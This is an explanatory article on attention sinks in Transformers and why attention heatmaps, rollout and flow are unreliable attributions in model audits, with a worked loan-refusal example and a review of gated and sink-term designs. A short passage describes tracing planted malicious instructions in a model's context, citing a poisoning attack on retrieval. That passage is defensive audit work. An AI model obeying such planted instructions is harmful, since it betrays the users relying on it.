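# Attention to no-op tokens and the reliability of attention-based attribution in audits

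## Attention, attribution and what an audit asks of them

Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, use attention to move information between the parts of a text. For each part, the network computes attention weights, which normally sum to one and determine how much each other part counts in the next step. These weights are easy to extract from a running model and display over the text as a heatmap, which looks like a record of what the model relied on. Researchers and people who check models for errors or bias have often treated it as such a record.

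Transformers often give most of their attention to tokens that contribute little to the output, such as a separator, a full stop or the first token in the text. An attention heatmap then has its strongest colour on those tokens. How much this matters depends on what the weights measure and what the auditor needs to know.

### Tokens and attention heads

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied BERT, an early Transformer, and found that about 8% of the words in its data were split into several tokens. To get word-level attention weights, the researchers added up the weights going to a split word's tokens and averaged the weights coming from them. A word-level heatmap therefore depends partly on how its maker chose to combine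 the token weights.

Software also adds special tokens to the text a model receives. BERT's software puts a classification token (CLS) at the beginning and a separator token (SEP) at the end, with further separators between passages. Many text generators start from a beginning-of-sequence token. Like full stops, these are delimiter tokens, which mark structure. Clark and colleagues suggested that parts of BERT use the separator as a "no-op", attending to it when there is nothing useful to gather. A token used this way is a no-op token.

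The unit that computes one set of weights is an attention head. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, the head multiplies the vector at each position *i* by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The query at *i* and the key at *j* together settle how much *i* attends to *j*. The value vector is what *j* passes on when *i* attends to it. In symbols,

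$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by $\sqrt{d}$, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. Its output $o_i$ is the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ is there for training: dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave the softmax with gradients too small to learn from.

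Most text generators are causal models, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The software sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The softmax gives every other position a positive weight, and these weights sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. This is part of the reason some tokens become attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention regardless of the input's content.

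Each term in the sum also depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies, so a large weight on a very short value vector barely changes the output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that attention weights alone do not reflect the magnitude of the vectors they act on.

### Many heads, many layers

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each attention block, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights, and stacked six layers in each half of their network. The version of BERT that Clark and colleagues examined has twelve layers of twelve heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for one piece of text. A display of such a model's attention therefore shows either one chosen head or an average over many.

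Each layer adds to what came before. Setting normalisation aside, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) treats the vector that leaves a layer at position *i* as a running sum. In the notation used above,

$$x_i^{\text{out}} = x_i^{\text{in}} + \sum_{n} o_i^{(n)} W^{(n)} + f_i$$

Here $o_i^{(n)}$ is the output of head *n*, the matrix $W^{(n)}$ maps it back to the model's full width, and $f_i$ is the output of a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The term $x_i^{\text{in}}$ is the vector that entered the layer at position *i*, which the residual connection carries past the layer and adds to the layer's output.

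Attention weights are harder to interpret for two reasons. A position that gives itself a tiny weight still keeps its own content, because the residual connection carries it forward. And from the second layer on, the vector at each position already includes content from other positions, so a tenth-layer weight on a position is not simply a weight on the word there.

### Attribution and faithfulness

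An attribution gives each input token a score meant to reflect how much the token contributed to a given output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) adds that the scores carry a sign if the method separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from those that pushed it down. Attention weights carry no sign, so a token that raises the chance of refusal can receive the same weight as one that lowers it.

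Researchers compute attributions in several ways. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector. Perturbation methods remove or alter a token, run the model again and compare the outputs. Attention-based methods chain attention weights through the layers, either alone or combined with the vectors they multiply. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent or which reference input to compare with. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Most attribution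 methods measure something weaker, and their results are causal only under assumptions that users rarely state.

An explanation can convince people without reflecting how the model works at all. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the prediction. They imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could recognize bad predictions by the highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Similarly, deleting the separators from an attention heatmap makes it look more sensible but doesn't show whether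 the remaining highlights are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, add that unfaithful explanations may hide a model's biases and so lead people to trust it more than they should.

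Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or set of inputs. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxy tests, such as erasing the top-ranked tokens and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

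### What auditors want to know

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific requirements, meant to identify risks and improve transparency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit for the leading developers, in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices. Such an audit covers information security and governance as well as models. Attribution is relevant to one small part of it, the behaviour of a particular model on particular inputs.

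Which attributions an auditor can compute depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, so they can delete a word and compare the results. To obtain attention weights or gradients, they need some access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary external audits of the leading proprietary systems had mostly analysed inputs and outputs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals too, in proportion to the audit's scope and intended level of assurance.

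Auditors use attributions to answer at least three kinds of question, and an attribution good enough for one may be useless for another. The most familiar question is which inputs drove a particular decision. A refused applicant may want to know this, and in some jurisdictions may have a legal right to an explanation. To answer it, the auditor needs a ranking that puts the most influential inputs first.

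It is harder to settle whether the model used a forbidden input, such as an applicant's race or gender, because a clean result has to establish that the input played no part. A low score does that only if the method never misses a contribution. Testing a model from the outside can also miss bias. Casper and colleagues warn that a system may satisfy simple statistical tests for non-discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports tests of whether input-based explanations help detect biased predictions about race, gender and religion in hate speech detection. Attention did rather well, supporting both human auditors and an automatic detector consistently, while one gradient-based score showed a substantial gap between the two. That supports using attention to flag suspect cases, but it would not justify clearing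 a model because the word "woman" received little attention.

An auditor may also start from a bad output and search a long context of documents or web pages for the text that caused it. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) call this context traceback in *TracLLM*. Their example is the advice from Google Search's AI Overviews to add glue to pizza sauce, which came from a joke Reddit comment in the model's context. After an attack, an auditor can use the same search to find malicious instructions planted in a document.

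Passages in a long context can jointly produce an output, or they can supply the same information. "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together lead a model to say that Alice is taller than Charlie, though neither sentence would do so alone. If a planted instruction and a genuine article both give the same release date, removing either one changes little because the other is enough. To handle both cases, Wang and colleagues score groups of passages by how their presence changes the probability of the output, then discard the low-scoring groups and split the rest until single passages remain. On one question-answering dataset, their method identified 89% of the texts planted by an attack called PoisonedRAG. A list of attention shares would not show whether two passages had jointly produced the output or had repeated each other.

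### The dispute over attention as explanation

Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit of their design that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Two years later, researchers began to dispute openly whether attention weights explain anything, at first in an older kind of network. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with recurrent models, which read a text word by word and keep a running state, with an attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and substituting very different weights should change the prediction.

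Jain and Wallace found only a weak match between attention and a gradient measure of each word's influence. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between the two averaged about 0.37, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. They then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model's attention fell heavily on "waste", but an alternative pattern that favoured "was" gave the same score of 0.01, where low means negative. Shuffling the weights at random moved the score by a median of 0.006. There were exceptions, such as when a model found signs of diabetes in a hospital discharge summary. Changing the attention did change the output there, probably because the decision depended on a few telling words.

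Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the search for alternative attention weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand for each example do not show that any real model would attend that way. Attention can also provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, so finding another explanation does not make the first one false.

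Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran a stricter test, training whole models to match the original predictions while attending differently. Such models exist, but their attention could not differ as much from the original as Jain and Wallace's example-by-example search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905, the adversarial weights 0.700, and equal weights 0.863. The learned attention evidently held information about which words matter. But on one of the four datasets the adversarial weights did just as well, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their findings should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one true, faithful account of a prediction.

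The two papers agree more than their titles suggest on what matters most to an auditor, which is that attention may offer a plausible explanation but should not be taken as faithful without a test. It is less clear how much of this applies to Transformers, which neither paper tested. Jain and Wallace suspected that the running state caused the problem, because the vector at each word already reflects the words around it by the time attention is computed. In simpler networks without that mixing, the correlation on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers mix information between words at each layer, so the same suspicion applies to them. They also attend heavily to separators and first tokens, which neither paper set out to study.

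### A loan refusal in three tokens

Suppose a causal model processes a loan application that consists of a beginning-of-sequence token (D), the word "renting" (A) and the word "defaulted" (B). The model refuses the loan, and the auditor reads this decision at position B. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses one attention head and one direction in the model's vector space, the refusal direction, along which a larger output makes refusal more likely. Each value vector then reduces to one number, its component along that direction.

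| | D (beginning of sequence) | A ("renting") | B ("defaulted") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Attention from B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Value along the refusal direction | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The zeros in the attention rows come from the causal mask, and each of those rows sums to one. At B the head's output along the refusal direction is

$$0.80 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.35$$

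If an auditor uses the attention weights at B as the attribution, the beginning-of-sequence token ranks first with 80% of the attention, "renting" a distant second, and "defaulted" last with 5%. The top-ranked token is the same in every application, and the applicant's default appears to have mattered least.

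## Why models send attention to tokens that contribute little

In the loan example, the beginning-of-sequence token receives 80% of the attention at B but contributes nothing to the refusal. This pattern is common in trained Transformers, and the usual explanation starts with the softmax.

### How a head outputs almost nothing

Many attention heads do a specific task, such as linking an object to its verb, that doesn't apply at most positions in a text. The softmax weights still sum to one, so a head that spread them evenly would add an average of unrelated value vectors to the position. The head can avoid this if one token has a value vector close to zero. The query and key vectors give that token a high score, so it gets nearly all the attention and the head's output is close to zero. The position's own vector then passes through the residual connection almost unchanged. When the text contains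 a token relevant to the head's task, that token gets a higher score and the head's output becomes large again.

Training does find this solution. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained a single head to output zero for inputs with a certain feature and to copy all other inputs. The head could in principle have produced zero by letting several value vectors cancel. In the runs they tested, it settled on one token whose value vector shrank towards zero. They also proved that a strong sink leaves little alternative. Suppose a position gives the sink *s* at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, and the head's output has length at most $\delta$. The other tokens can add at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector, so

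$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If 95% of the attention goes to the sink and the output is zero, and the longest value vector has length 10, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.53.

The explanation also depends on training penalizing heads for adding noise at positions where they have nothing to gather. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tested something close to this by training models of about one million parameters to look up a value in a noisy sequence. With the same architecture and data, the first token drew 31.6% of the attention when training scored the model's prediction at every position, and 4.9% when training scored only the final answer. The direction fits the explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain because three runs of the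 version scored at every position gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. Both versions also answered only about a third of the questions correctly, while picking a value from the sequence at random would score 25%.

### The separator in BERT

The no-op idea goes back to 2019, when Clark and colleagues ran BERT on about 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to the separator. Most segments were close to the full length and had two separators, so an even split would have given the separators about 1/64 of the attention. Heads in the early layers favoured the classification token, and heads in the last layers favoured full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads may favour these tokens because the two special tokens are in every input and training never masks them, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens apart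 from "the".

The separator does not appear to collect a summary of the segment for other heads to read. If it did, it should attend broadly to the segment, but over 90% of its attention goes to separators. The behavior of heads with a recognizable function also suggests that attention to the separator is a no-op. In one head of the eighth layer, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the most-attended word is the correct verb 86.8% of the time. Words that are not nouns have no corresponding verb, and in that head they mostly attend to the separator.

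A third piece of evidence came from gradients. For each attention weight, the researchers computed how much a small change in it would alter BERT's training loss. From layer 5, where attention to the separator becomes high, these gradients become very small. In the notation of the previous section, with *L* for the loss,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

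A tiny gradient therefore means that adding slightly more or less of the separator's value vector would hardly change the loss. It does not show what would happen if the separator were removed and its large share of attention went to other tokens, because that would be a large change to several weights at once.

### The first token in text generators

In causal text generators, the sink is usually the first token. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, cite a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the beginning-of-sequence token, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

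In a causal model, the first position can attend only to itself, so its vectors in every layer depend only on the first token. If that token is always the beginning-of-sequence token, these vectors are the same for every input, and every later position can attend to them.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token scores highly because of the direction of its key vector. In Llama 3 8B, this key points in nearly the same direction as the queries at other positions, although the token's key and value vectors are both much shorter than those of other tokens. The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and here the high cosine outweighs the key's short length. The key therefore acts like a bias, a learned constant that raises one score whatever the query is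 about.

Gu and colleagues then trained models of about 60 million parameters and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In the ordinary design, 18% of heads met this threshold. When the researchers gave each head an artificial key with a value vector fixed at zero, 73% of heads used that key as a sink and none used the first token, and the model predicted text just as well. As they lengthened the artificial key's value vector, the sink moved back to the first token. This is good evidence that the model puts spare attention where it adds least to the output.

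The content of the text makes little difference. In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the heads still met the same threshold on sequences of random tokens, compared with 99% on natural text. An auditor would see much the same bright column in the heatmap for random tokens as for a real loan application.

Attention mixes information between positions in every layer, and in a deep model with a long input, repeated mixing can make the vectors at different positions too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they slow this down. They replaced one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B with a near-synonym, such as "greatest" with "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. The vectors at other positions changed much more when the prompt had no beginning-of-sequence token.

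If this is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token over 80% of their attention rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Those models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. A cleaner test compared models of about 120 million parameters trained on the same number of tokens but in passages of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token passages had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer passages had many more.

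The over-mixing account is compatible with the no-op account, since a head that outputs almost nothing also does almost no mixing. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B illustrates this. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plotted, the beginning-of-sequence token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

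### No single mechanism

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out which parameters create the sink in the smallest GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector at the start, and each head adds a learned constant, the query bias $b_q$, to every query. Leaving out the corresponding constant for keys, the score from position *i* to position *j* before scaling is

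$$(x_i W_q + b_q)\cdot(x_j W_k) = x_i W_q\cdot x_j W_k + b_q\cdot x_j W_k$$

The last term does not depend on *i*, so it raises or lowers the score of position *j* equally for every position that can attend to it. This term is exceptionally large for the first position because the feed-forward network in the first layer turns the first position vector into a vector with three very large coordinates, and the key matrices in later layers map these onto the direction of the query bias.

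To check that these parts cause the sink, the researchers disabled them one at a time on 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code. Without intervention, later tokens gave the first position 56.3% of their attention. Setting the query bias to zero reduced this share to 25.1%, and replacing the first position vector with the second reduced it to 1.7%. Erasing the first token's own embedding left the share at 56.1%, so this sink comes from the position and hardly depends on the word there. Zeroing the three key-matrix columns that read the very large coordinates reduced the share to 36.7%, while zeroing three random columns had no visible effect.

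Yet none of these parts is necessary for sinks in general. Many models have no query bias and still have strong sinks, and other researchers have found sinks in Transformers without feed-forward networks and in Transformers without position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different circuits, and that a fix aimed at one component may fail in a model that does not use it. Their explanation of how GPT-2 produces a sink is also incomplete, since a substantial part of the sink survived some of the interventions. They leave open why training favours a sink.

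Sinks can also occur at tokens other than the first. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) covers 11 model families and describes sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers, and draw less attention than the first token but still a significant amount. Blanking out the first column of a heatmap doesn't remove these sinks, so it is safer for an auditor to measure where a given model's sinks are than to assume they are all at the first token.

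### Sinks that carry information

Some sinks absorb spare attention and also mark the tokens that attend to them. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes this mechanism in sinks on later tokens and calls it "catch, tag, release". When several tokens attend to the same sink, its value vector adds the same mark to each of them, and deeper layers can use that mark to tell this group of tokens from others.

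They proved that a two-layer model can compute an average this way. Suppose the input is 7, a separator, 2 and 4, and the task is to average the numbers after the separator. In the first layer, 2 and 4 attend almost entirely to the separator, which gives them both a large tag. The 7 comes before the separator and cannot attend to it, so it gets no such tag. In the second layer, the last position divides its attention evenly among the tagged numbers and outputs 3. A heatmap of the first layer would show nearly all the attention from 2 and 4 on the separator, which holds none of the numbers. But without the tags it provides, the second layer could not exclude the 7.

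The evidence from a real model is weaker. In Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head with two sinks in the third layer. The head's outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to, and similar clusters remained in layer 17. This shows that the mark survives, but not that later layers use it. They also compressed the model by half with three methods, two of which removed some of the sinks. The model compressed with the method that preserved the sinks improved more when given worked examples in the prompt, but the methods differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues see their account as an addition to the no-op explanation, which they think is probably right for the first token.

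Punctuation can also hold information about the text. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested this by setting the vectors of chosen tokens to zero partway through GPT-2 and checking whether the model could still answer a question. In layers 7 to 11, it did well with almost only the full stops and question marks left, and badly with only those removed. By that depth, the punctuation held what the model needed from the words. The result was less clear in other models. Punctuation was sufficient in only the first and last layers of a DeepSeek model. In a Gemma model, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

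*LLM-Microscope* (2025) provides further evidence that models store content at punctuation and basic function words. Deleting these tokens from prompts consistently lowered accuracy, especially on a test that requires finding small facts in a long text. Accuracy fell even when GPT-4o chose the deletions and was instructed not to change the meaning. But deletion also makes a prompt look unlike the text a model was trained on, so these losses are weaker evidence of stored content than the GPT-2 experiment.

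A bright column in an attention heatmap can come from different computations. Fesser and colleagues call the two extremes an adaptive no-op, in which the attended token contributes little, and a broadcast. In a broadcast, many positions attend to one token whose value vector has ordinary length, so they all receive nearly the same substantial update. When the researchers trained a small model to copy one token's content to every position, it developed a sink (a token that draws much of the attention) whose value vector was about as long as the other tokens'. They found both kinds of sink in pretrained image models. Attention weights alone cannot distinguish the two, so the length of a sink's value vector is a useful first check.

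### No content and no effect

An auditor who says that a token contributes little may mean that it carries no content about the input or that it has no effect on the computation. A token can carry no content about the input and still affect the computation.

The beginning-of-sequence token in a causal model is the clearest case. Its vectors are identical for every loan application, so they cannot contain anything about the applicant. Its score still counts in the softmax denominator, so a high score shrinks every other token's weight. In the loan example, it leaves 20% of B's attention for the two words. Without it, they would share all of the attention, and the head's output would be five times as large. A trained model can depend heavily on this effect. Barbero and colleagues trained a model with the beginning-of-sequence token always in first position, and its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56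 when they left the token out.

Fesser and colleagues separated the two properties experimentally in image models. For sinks that looked like no-ops, setting the value vector to zero had little effect on the model's final representations, while blocking attention to the sink disrupted them. For broadcast sinks, removing the value vector's contribution was enough to disrupt the representations.

If a refused applicant asks which part of the application counted against them, the auditor can leave the beginning-of-sequence token out of the ranking, because every applicant has the same one. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one is riskier. "Renting" would go from 15% to 75%, and a head that did very little would appear to have drawn heavily on that word. The large share on this token is useful information about the head, and rescaling would hide it.

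Attention to full stops is riskier to dismiss. By the middle layers, the full stop after "The applicant defaulted in 2019" may hold that fact, and the model may draw on it for the decision by attending to the full stop. An auditor who dismisses all punctuation as a sink could discard the evidence they were looking for.

### Designs that reduce sinks

If sinks form because a head cannot output nothing, then giving it another way to do so should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after the attention sum:

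$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at the current position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each result into a gate value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each entry of the head's output by its own gate value. When the gate values are near zero, so is the head's output, whatever the attention weights are. The researchers trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model and measured the average share of attention on the first token.

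| Version | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% |
| Gate on the output, separate value for each entry | 4.8% |
| Gate on the output, one value per head | 7.3% |
| Gate on the output, shared between heads | 30.1% |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% |
| Gate on the output, same for every input | 36.4% |
| Gate on the output that cannot go below one half | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that can almost close, depending on the current position. In an ordinary model, a no-op token lets each head reduce its output in the same way, so the comparison supports the no-op explanation as well as the gated design. The best gated version also predicted text better than the model without a gate.

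Most later tests also found that gates can reduce attention sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates computed from the current vector eliminated sinks when each head or each entry had its own gate, whereas gates that depended only on the position or the original token did not. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), first-token concentration developed during training in models without gates and was much weaker in models with them. The exception is a test on tiny models by Rizwan and colleagues, who call their result inconclusive. The drop from 31.6% to 26.1% was well within the variation between runs. Their short training run had barely closed the gates, which had an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large model of Qiu and colleagues.

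A gate may also change which kinds of sinks a model has. In the image models that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating eliminated the sinks they detected as no-ops but increased broadcast sinks. Gating also creates a new problem for anyone reading a model's heatmaps, because the gate acts after the attention weights, which still sum to one. A head can put most of its attention on "defaulted" and then have its output multiplied by nearly zero, and the heatmap would not show that multiplication.

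A different approach is to add a learned sink term to the softmax. Each head gets a constant *b* that acts as the score of a phantom token with a value vector of zero. With $s_{ij}$ for the scaled score from *i* to *j*, the new weights are

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})} = \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma\!\Big(\log\sum_l \exp(s_{il}) - b\Big)$$

The second form follows from a proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). It shows that the sink term is itself a kind of gate, because the term multiplies all of a position's weights by the same number. That number is small when no token scores highly, and multiplying by it leaves the weights' ranking unchanged.

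*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) compares this term with gates on the value vectors in models of 10 million to 350 million parameters. The learned term removed the first-token sink. A gate computed from each value vector alone did not, consistent with the result of Qiu and colleagues, because such a gate cannot adjust to the current position. It still improved the model, which Wang attributes to the gate's ability to filter noise out of the value vectors. At 10 million parameters, nearly all the gain from gating came from letting heads output nothing, but at 350 million, filtering contributed as much as this did.

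If the loan model had a learned sink term that took the 80% of attention now on the beginning-of-sequence token, the weights on "renting" and "defaulted" would still be 0.15 and 0.05, and the output would still be 0.35. The meaningless token would no longer top the ranking, but "renting" would, even though it adds 0.15 to the refusal and "defaulted" adds 0.20. Taking the sink out of the ranking does not correct for differences between the remaining tokens' value vectors.

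The most direct remedy is to drop the requirement that weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately, so all of a head's weights can be small at once. In models with one billion parameters, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, though the loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07). In their smaller models, the sink returned when they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, which indicates that the sink is closely tied to that constraint.

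Some of these designs are already in released models. OpenAI's gpt-oss gives each head a learned sink term, as Wang notes, so the head's weights on real tokens sum to less than one. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, released their gated models, and other developers have since adopted the gate. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a fixed-size running memory, so an ordinary attention heatmap could cover only about a quarter of its layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

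## How sinks distort attention rollout and attention flow

A heatmap of one layer shows where that layer's heads attend, but the model's decision depends on all the layers, which mix content between positions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout and attention flow, two ways to trace attention back to the input, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Both need only the attention weights, so they are easy to set up. They also carry a sink's share of attention from layer to layer, and in a causal model that share grows with depth.

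### The two algorithms

Let $A_l$ be the attention matrix of layer *l*, averaged over its heads, so that row *i* holds the weights from position *i*. To account for the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema add the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and rescale each row to sum to one:

$$M_l = 0.5\,A_l + 0.5\,I$$

Half of each row then represents attention, and half represents the position's own vector. This split is the same for every layer and model, regardless of the actual lengths of the attention output and the position's own vector.

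Attention rollout multiplies these mixed matrices from the top layer down:

$$R = M_L\, M_{L-1} \cdots M_1$$

Entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of top-layer position *i* that rollout traces to input token *j*. The matrix product computes this share by multiplying the weights along each path from *i* down to *j* and summing over all paths. Each row of *R* sums to one.

Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities. Each position in each layer is a junction, and a pipe of capacity $M_l(i,j)$ runs from position *i* above the layer to position *j* below it. For each input token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest flow that can run from the output position to that token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe, so consecutive weights of 0.5 and 0.4 count for 0.4 in flow but 0.2 in rollout.

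Abnar and Zuidema report that, for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, rollout takes on the order of $dn^2$ steps and flow takes on the order of $d^2n^4$. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 32 million steps for rollout and a million billion for flow. The rollout figure fits computing the scores for a single output position, since multiplying full matrices takes about $n^3$ steps per layer.

### The original evidence

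Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model had no causal mask, gave its answer at a classification token, and was right 96% of the time. To measure each word's importance, they replaced the words one at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and each attribution's scores on 2,000 sentences.

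| Correlation with blank-out scores | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, attention rollout and attention flow both clearly beat raw attention. However, raw attention in the first layer did about as well as rollout through all six layers. Results also varied widely between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 for rollout at the last layer.

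The second test used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. Over only 100 sentences, the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw attention, compared with 0.54, 0.61 and 0.46 in the small model. The two tests differ in both model and task, so the drop has no single explanation, but sinks may have contributed. BERT attends heavily to its separators. In the examples from the small model, raw attention was almost uniform above the third layer, so rollout had no strong sink to propagate.

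Abnar and Zuidema warned that their analysis covered only models without a causal mask. They wrote that in a causal model, attention rollout and attention flow will both be biased toward the first tokens, and that users should correct for how many positions each position can attend to before using either method. They gave no formula for the correction.

### Why the first token absorbs the scores

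The first position in a causal model can attend only to itself, so its row in every mixed matrix has a one on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A path that reaches the first position therefore stays there down to the input, which makes that position an absorbing state in the theory of random walks.

Suppose that every other position gives the first token a share *s* of its attention in each layer. After mixing with the residual connection, the first token has *s*/2 of the row and the other tokens have $1 - s/2$. Each further layer multiplies what is left on the other tokens by the same factor. After *L* layers,

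$$\text{share on all other tokens} = \left(1 - \frac{s}{2}\right)^{L}$$

With *s* = 0.6, this is about 1.4% after 12 layers and 0.001% after 32. If the share differs between layers, the result is the product of each layer's factor. A value of 0.6 is realistic. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), the 4,096th token's attention to the first token, averaged over 256 texts, was often more than half in all but the two bottom layers.

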